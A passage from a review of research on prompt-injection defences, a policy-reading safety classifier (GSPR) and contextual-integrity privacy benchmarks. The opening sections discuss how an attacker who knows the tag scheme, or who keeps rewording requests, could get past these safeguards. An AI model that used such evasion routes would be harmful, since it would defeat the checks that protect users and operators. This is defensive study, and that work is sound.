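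With the defence, attacks on retrieved documents succeeded at most 4.00% of the time on the SQuAD test and 7.00% on the TriviaQA test across three small open models. On GPT-4o-mini, each of the five attacks succeeded 0.22% of the time on SQuAD, compared with 33.56% to 93.78% without a defence. Splitting the document into lines without asking for tags barely helped. Accuracy on clean question-answering tasks stayed the same or improved, but accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell by an average of 1.53 points. The prompt needs two examples of the format because, without them, some models formatted their responses incorrectly and the filter deleted correct answers.

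Chen and colleagues call attacks by someone who knows the system "highly impractical", because developers rarely disclose its details. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew the tag could get the model to label the injected answer with it, and they suggest choosing a random tag for each request. With random tags, the standard attacks succeeded at most 0.56% of the time, but these tests did not include an attacker who knows the method. Because the model can see the tag, an injected instruction might get the model to use it without the attacker guessing it.

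The group also publishes studies of attacks, some of which overcome existing prompt injection defences, according to abstracts on the ACL Anthology's author page, *Haoran Li*.

### A filter that reads the policy

A safeguard model checks what goes into or comes out of another model. Many safeguards learn a fixed list of forbidden categories, so a school that wants to block requests for exam answers may not have a suitable category. GSPR, which appeared at EMNLP 2026, instead receives the safety policy as part of its input. It decides whether a text is safe, names any rule it breaks and gives a short explanation.

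Li and colleagues trained GSPR on 19 sets of rules containing 167 policies in total. They varied which rules appeared in the prompt, so the model had to read them rather than memorise one list. Training began with 1,383 sample explanations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had received the correct labels. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. The reward for an answer is

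R = R_format × (α₁ · R_safety + α₂ · R_category), with α₁ + α₂ = 1

R_safety is 1 if the model correctly judges the text safe or unsafe, and R_category is 1 if it names the correct category; each is 0 otherwise. R_format is 0 if the answer breaks the required format, mixes languages or repeats itself too much. It is 0.5 if the whole answer is at least 2.5 times as long as its reasoning section, and 1 otherwise. With equal weights, an answer with the right safety judgement but the wrong category would earn 0.5 if R_format is 1, and 0.25 if R_format is 0.5.

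The table compares two versions of GSPR with the models they started from and with other safeguards. "Seen" rules were in GSPR's training data. Length is the average number of words per response on the seen rules.

| Model | Safe or unsafe, seen | Category, seen | Safe or unsafe, new | Category, new | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSPR on Qwen2.5-7B | 85.7% | 78.3% | 92.8% | 79.7% | 34 |
| GSPR on Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 77.9% | 93.1% | 79.9% | 78 |
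| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 78.3% | 42.0% | 86.9% | 54.5% | 142 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 83.9% | 72.1% | 92.7% | 76.5% | 371 |
| RSafe on Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 30.2% | 91.6% | 25.2% | 188 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 81.6% | 70.0% | 91.3% | 77.4% | 3 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 78.6% | 1.8% | 91.8% | 6.0% | 1 |

GSPR's largest lead is in naming categories. Llama Guard scores low because it uses its own fixed output format and ignores the categories in the prompt. RSafe had the same training data as GSPR but a fixed list of rules and no category reward. The comparison with untrained Qwen3-8B is more informative, because that model can already read a policy. On new rules, GSPR improved Qwen3-8B's category accuracy by only 3.4 points and its safety accuracy by 0.4. The gains over Qwen2.5-7B were 25 and 6 points.

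GSPR also takes much less computation to run than other safeguards that explain their decisions, judging by the number of words each generates. This count leaves out the computation needed to read the policy. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard generate even fewer words, but they gave no explanations in these tests. Training GSPR requires a machine with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors. The training reward checks the labels and the format but not the reasoning, so a high score does not show that the explanation gives the real basis for the decision.

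GSPR has to handle harmful requests, jailbreak attempts, and unsafe answers to harmless questions. Li and colleagues tested it on existing collections of prompts and responses. The main experiments do not include an attacker who knows GSPR and keeps rewording a request until the filter accepts it.

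## Judging privacy by context and law

In the ChatGPT study, a correct email address in a reply counted as a leak, regardless of who asked for it or why. Since 2024, Li has argued that this measure of privacy is too narrow. In *Privacy Checklist*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) write that "privacy is not solely about PII patterns". They treat privacy as a reasoning problem, in which a system works out who is sending what information to whom, about whom and on what terms, and then checks whether the rules allow it.

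### The five parameters of contextual integrity

The idea comes from contextual integrity (CI), a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Privacy in this theory does not mean secrecy. Information may move as long as it moves in a way that fits the norms of its social setting, and medicine, work and family life have different norms. Five parameters describe each flow. Suppose a family doctor has just diagnosed a patient with epilepsy:

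| Parameter | Acceptable flow | Unacceptable flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Family doctor | Family doctor |
| Recipient | Neurologist | Patient's employer |
| Subject | Patient | Patient |
| Information type | Diagnosis of epilepsy | Diagnosis of epilepsy |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Without the patient's permission |

A filter that looks for names and diagnoses would find the same words in both messages, so it would have to block both or allow both. The conditions for sharing matter as well as the recipient. If the patient signs a form that lets the doctor inform the employer, the second message may become acceptable.

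Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GoldCoin*, express legal rules in the same terms. Simplified, a rule has the form

sender's role ∧ recipient's role ∧ subject's role ∧ information type ∧ transmission principles → permit or forbid

where ∧ means "and". Their example is a provision of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, that permits one doctor to send a patient's blood test results to another for planning treatment.

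### Two ways to apply a health privacy law

Fan and Li contributed equally to *GoldCoin*, and Li was its corresponding author. Fan and colleagues wanted to train models to judge HIPAA cases but found few public court cases, so they made synthetic ones. They used GPT-4 to sort 691 HIPAA provisions and identified 269 that permit a disclosure and 40 that forbid one. GPT-4 then wrote short stories to illustrate each of these 309 provisions. The researchers discarded stories that left out a role, cited the wrong provision or gave the wrong verdict, and kept one for each provision. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on these cases.

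The test used 107 real court cases to which HIPAA applied. Training raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 50.47% to 75.70%, and the best of the four models reached 79.44%. But *Privacy Checklist* counts 87 permitted and 20 prohibited disclosures among these cases, so a program that always answered "permitted" would score 81.3%.

Accuracy alone does not show what the training achieved. The published scores imply that the trained Mistral-7B caught 13 of the 20 prohibited disclosures and wrongly flagged 19 of the 87 permitted ones. It named the correct provision in only 51.40% of cases, so in about a quarter of cases it must have reached the right verdict from the wrong rule.

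*Privacy Checklist*, which appeared at NAACL 2025, gives the model a searchable version of HIPAA without changing the model itself. GPT-4 labelled each provision as a permission, a prohibition or a definition and extracted its parameters. It also labelled the cross-references between provisions, which *GoldCoin* had omitted, as support or exceptions. Two of the researchers and a law student checked the permissions and prohibitions.

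Legal terms make the search harder. A search for "surgeon" will not find a rule about a "covered entity", HIPAA's term for health care providers, health plans and clearinghouses. The model therefore restates the case in legal language before the search, and a graph of 296 roles links everyday job titles to legal categories. The model then reads the retrieved provisions and judges the case.

On 214 real cases, half of them outside HIPAA, the best search method raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 86.91% to 89.71%. Prohibited cases remained difficult. Llama 3 8B identified 9 of the 20 with the same method and 11 when simply asked for a verdict. Li and colleagues found that models tend to assume a rule's conditions are met when a case description does not mention them. They conclude that current models are not ready to act as legal agents.

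### More laws and a trained judge

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, ACL 2025) extended the test to two European laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The benchmark has 6,348 cases under the three laws, plus a small set from an American civil liberties group.

| Law | Permitted | Prohibited | Not applicable |
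|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 86 | 19 | 106 |
| GDPR | 675 | 2,462 | 0 |
| AI Act | 1,029 | 971 | 1,000 |

The prohibited GDPR cases are real ones from the EU, but the permitted cases come from company privacy policies and synthetic stories. A model might score well by distinguishing penalty decisions from privacy policies, without applying the law to either. The permitted labels also depend on the researchers' assumption that the policies are lawful because companies write them carefully to meet the rules.

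There were no cases to collect for the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The researchers instead used an online questionnaire that organisations can fill in to find out whether the Act permits their system. They listed 3,000 possible sequences of answers and had GPT-4o write a story for each. They acknowledge that the stories often lack coherence.

In direct tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.66% on the GDPR cases and 72.90% on the AI Act cases. Asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably help, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the GDPR cases from 92.03% to 65.69%. Supplying the correct CI parameters and the applicable provisions improved results, so finding the right rule is a large part of the difficulty.

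Wenbin Hu led the next project, *Context Reasoner* (EMNLP 2025), with Li as corresponding author. Hu, Li and colleagues trained OpenThinker-7B, an open reasoning model, on 80% of these cases. They first trained it on 5,080 explanations by DeepSeek-R1 that had passed a correctness check, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The final model averaged 88.29% across the three laws, compared with 79.71% for the original model.

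Most of that gain came before reinforcement learning, since the explanations alone brought the average to 87.36%. Judging by the scores, reinforcement learning added a net three correct GDPR cases, one HIPAA case and no AI Act cases. It helped more with questions about who the sender or recipient was, where accuracy rose from 71.75% to 75.33%. Hu and colleagues do not address conflicts between laws, although a company may have to obey both the GDPR and the AI Act.

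*MCIP* (2025) applies contextual integrity to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Its Model Contextual Integrity Protocol adds logs of each information flow and a guard model trained on those logs to detect unsafe interactions.

### Asking what a description leaves out

*ContextLens*, which appeared at ACL 2026 with Li as first author, tackles the assumptions that models make about missing facts. The model does not give the verdict. It answers questions about separate provisions, and fixed rules combine the answers. The method needs no training, but people with legal knowledge must check how it divides each law. For the GDPR, the four parts are, from highest priority to lowest:

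| Part | What it covers | GDPR articles |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the law applies | 2 and 3 |
| Special conditions | Children, sensitive data, employment, transfers abroad and other particular situations | 8–11, 44 and 86–89 |
| Common provisions | Lawful grounds for using data, people's rights and some duties of organisations | 6, 13–18, 20–22, 40 and 42 |
| General principles | Fairness, data minimisation and other basic values | 5 |

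The order follows a principle of legal interpretation under which a specific rule prevails over a general one. The assessment then works as follows:

1. The model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each provision. "Not sure" means that the provision is relevant but the description lacks the necessary facts.
2. The rules combine the answers within each part. One lawful ground under Article 6 is enough, for example, but an organisation must respect all the principles in Article 5.
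3. If the parts agree, their shared verdict stands. If they conflict, the part with higher priority decides.
4. If nothing confirms that the law permits the activity, the verdict is "prohibited".

The software also lists the provisions marked "not sure", because the missing facts might change the verdict. Li and colleagues chose "prohibited" as the default because they consider wrongly permitting a violation worse than wrongly flagging a lawful activity. They say a person should review verdicts that result from uncertainty.

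For the AI Act, the model answers ten questions from the online questionnaire. Eight of them allow "none of the above", which serves the same purpose as "not sure". The software then follows the answers through the questionnaire to a verdict.

The paper opens with the example of a person who agrees to ChatGPT's terms and conditions. Suppose the description adds only that the person lives in the EU. The GDPR then applies, and consent is a lawful ground under Article 6. But Article 8 sets extra conditions for children, and the description doesn't include the person's age, so the answer for Article 8 is "not sure". If nothing else breaks a rule, the method should return "permitted" and list Article 8 as a reason the verdict might be wrong.

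If the person is 12 and no parent has authorised the consent, the answer for Article 8 becomes "no". Article 8 is a special condition, so it overrides Article 6 and the verdict becomes "prohibited". With a parent's authorisation, the verdict would be "permitted". For a 14-year-old, the method would also need the country, because Article 8 sets the age of consent at 16 but lets member states lower it to 13.

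Some legal scholars argue that special conditions add to Article 6 rather than replace it, so an organisation using health data must satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9. Li and colleagues acknowledge this view but let the special conditions override Article 6.

### Results under the two European laws

The researchers tested *ContextLens* on 628 GDPR cases and 600 AI Act cases from PrivaCI-Bench. The table compares it with asking the same model directly for a verdict.

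| Model or rule | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.19% | 91.87% | 71.16% | 88.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.88% | 88.85% | 58.67% | 86.60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.44% | 80.89% | 84.00% | 86.31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.03% | 83.12% | 80.00% | 89.16% |
| GPT-5 | 87.57% | 81.85% | 74.83% | 86.33% |
| Always "prohibited" | 76.1% | – | 31.2% | – |

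Of the 628 GDPR cases, 478 are prohibited, so always answering "prohibited" would score 76.1%. GPT-4o-mini did much better than that on its own, but got two fewer cases right with ContextLens. Of the eight models the researchers tested, only Llama 3.1 8B did better on the GDPR cases with ContextLens than without it. DeepSeek-R1 with ContextLens scored less than five points above 76.1%.

Li and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' losses in accuracy partly to their marking provisions as uncertain too often, which triggers the default verdict more often. But when the researchers excluded the cases decided by default, Gemini's accuracy rose only to 85.09%, still well below its direct score.

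All eight models improved on the AI Act. Because of these gains, the paper claims the best overall performance. GPT-4o-mini with ContextLens averaged 89.99% across the AI Act and the GDPR, compared with 88.25% for Context Reasoner, which did slightly better on the GDPR.

The AI Act test favours ContextLens, however. GPT-4o wrote each story from a set of answers to a questionnaire, and the same questionnaire determined the correct label. ContextLens asks the model the same questions and follows the same paths to a verdict. A high score therefore shows that the model can recover the answers behind a story. It is weaker evidence of how the method would handle a real dispute, where the facts do not come from a questionnaire.

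### One label for an incomplete case

ContextLens found that nearly every benchmark case was missing facts. With GPT-4o-mini, 99.04% of the GDPR cases and all the AI Act cases had at least one gap, with an average of more than five gaps per case. Two graduate students with legal training reviewed samples and almost always agreed that the gaps were real. But the three models in this analysis often listed different gaps for the GDPR cases, with an agreement score of 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

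Many of the missing facts probably would not change the verdict. GPT-4o-mini reported missing facts about Articles 40 and 42 in 90.12% of the cases it judged correctly. Those articles concern codes of conduct and certification, which are voluntary, so an organisation does not break the law by having neither. Missing facts about Article 6 matter more, because using personal data without a lawful ground is illegal. GPT-4o-mini reported them in 39.86% of the cases it judged correctly and 68.62% of those it judged wrongly. The "nearly 100%" figure therefore makes the problem look worse than it is, but many cases do lack facts that could decide them.

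This makes the accuracy scores harder to interpret. The prohibited GDPR cases in PrivaCI-Bench average 56 words, while the authorities that decided the original cases could examine much more evidence. A model that matches the label has predicted an authority's decision from a short summary. It may have used sound legal reasoning, or it may have treated any reported incident as a probable violation.

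The permitted cases have a different problem, as shown by one in which Microsoft updates its privacy policy and tells its users. The benchmark label is "permitted", but Gemini with ContextLens found no confirmed lawful ground, so the rules returned "prohibited". Li and colleagues count this as an error but say the activity may in fact be prohibited. A more careful answer would be that it depends on how Microsoft uses the data and on what basis, but that answer would get no credit under the benchmark's scoring.

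Accuracy against one label can still show whether a method agrees with past decisions, but not whether a model detects when it lacks the facts to decide, which is the ability *ContextLens* is meant to add. Pairs of descriptions that differ in one decisive fact, such as the age of the person consenting, would test this ability better. A good method would change its verdict when the fact changed and withhold a firm verdict when the fact was missing. Li and colleagues call for benchmarks that include realistic uncertainty.

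### Lawful but still a violation

Contextual integrity concerns social norms, but Li's benchmarks test compliance with law. Fan and colleagues argue that law is more practical to use because it is standardised, while social expectations are subjective and hard to define. Court decisions also provide verdicts to compare with a model's answers, and companies have to obey the law whatever their users expect.

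Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that several papers, including *GoldCoin* and *Privacy Checklist*, "conflate 'compliance violation' with 'privacy violation.'" They give the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Norms also differ between communities in ways that a statute may not capture. They add that these problems do not make the existing research obsolete.

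A law's limited scope creates another gap. Suppose a colleague overhears that the patient has epilepsy and tells the employer. HIPAA does not normally govern what colleagues say to each other, so the correct benchmark label would be "not applicable". Yet many people would see the disclosure as a clear breach of privacy. Contextual integrity can explain why, because the diagnosis has moved from a confidential setting to one where the patient could lose their job over it.

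Nissenbaum's theory also lets people challenge the norms themselves. When a new practice breaks an established norm, the analyst asks who gains and who loses, how the practice affects values such as fairness and democracy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Under this test, a practice may be acceptable even though it breaks a norm, or unacceptable even though the law permits it. Context Reasoner cannot learn to make that judgement from its reward, which depends only on whether its verdict matches the legal label.

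*PrivaCI-Bench*, which appeared a month after this criticism, cites Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's account of the theory but does not answer their objection to using law in place of norms. *ContextLens* relies even more on law. It cites Nissenbaum as a motivation, but its questions follow legal articles and categories rather than the five parameters. It is best understood as a legal compliance tool, which would be useful to a company's lawyers even if it did not capture everything people mean by privacy.

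Other researchers have tried to train models on norms more directly. Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used about 700 synthetic examples with varied rules about what to disclose. Their models revealed less inappropriate information, including on PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark that tests what AI assistants disclose when they act and use tools. This evaluation comes closer to testing social expectations, although the synthetic training examples may not reflect the norms of any actual community.
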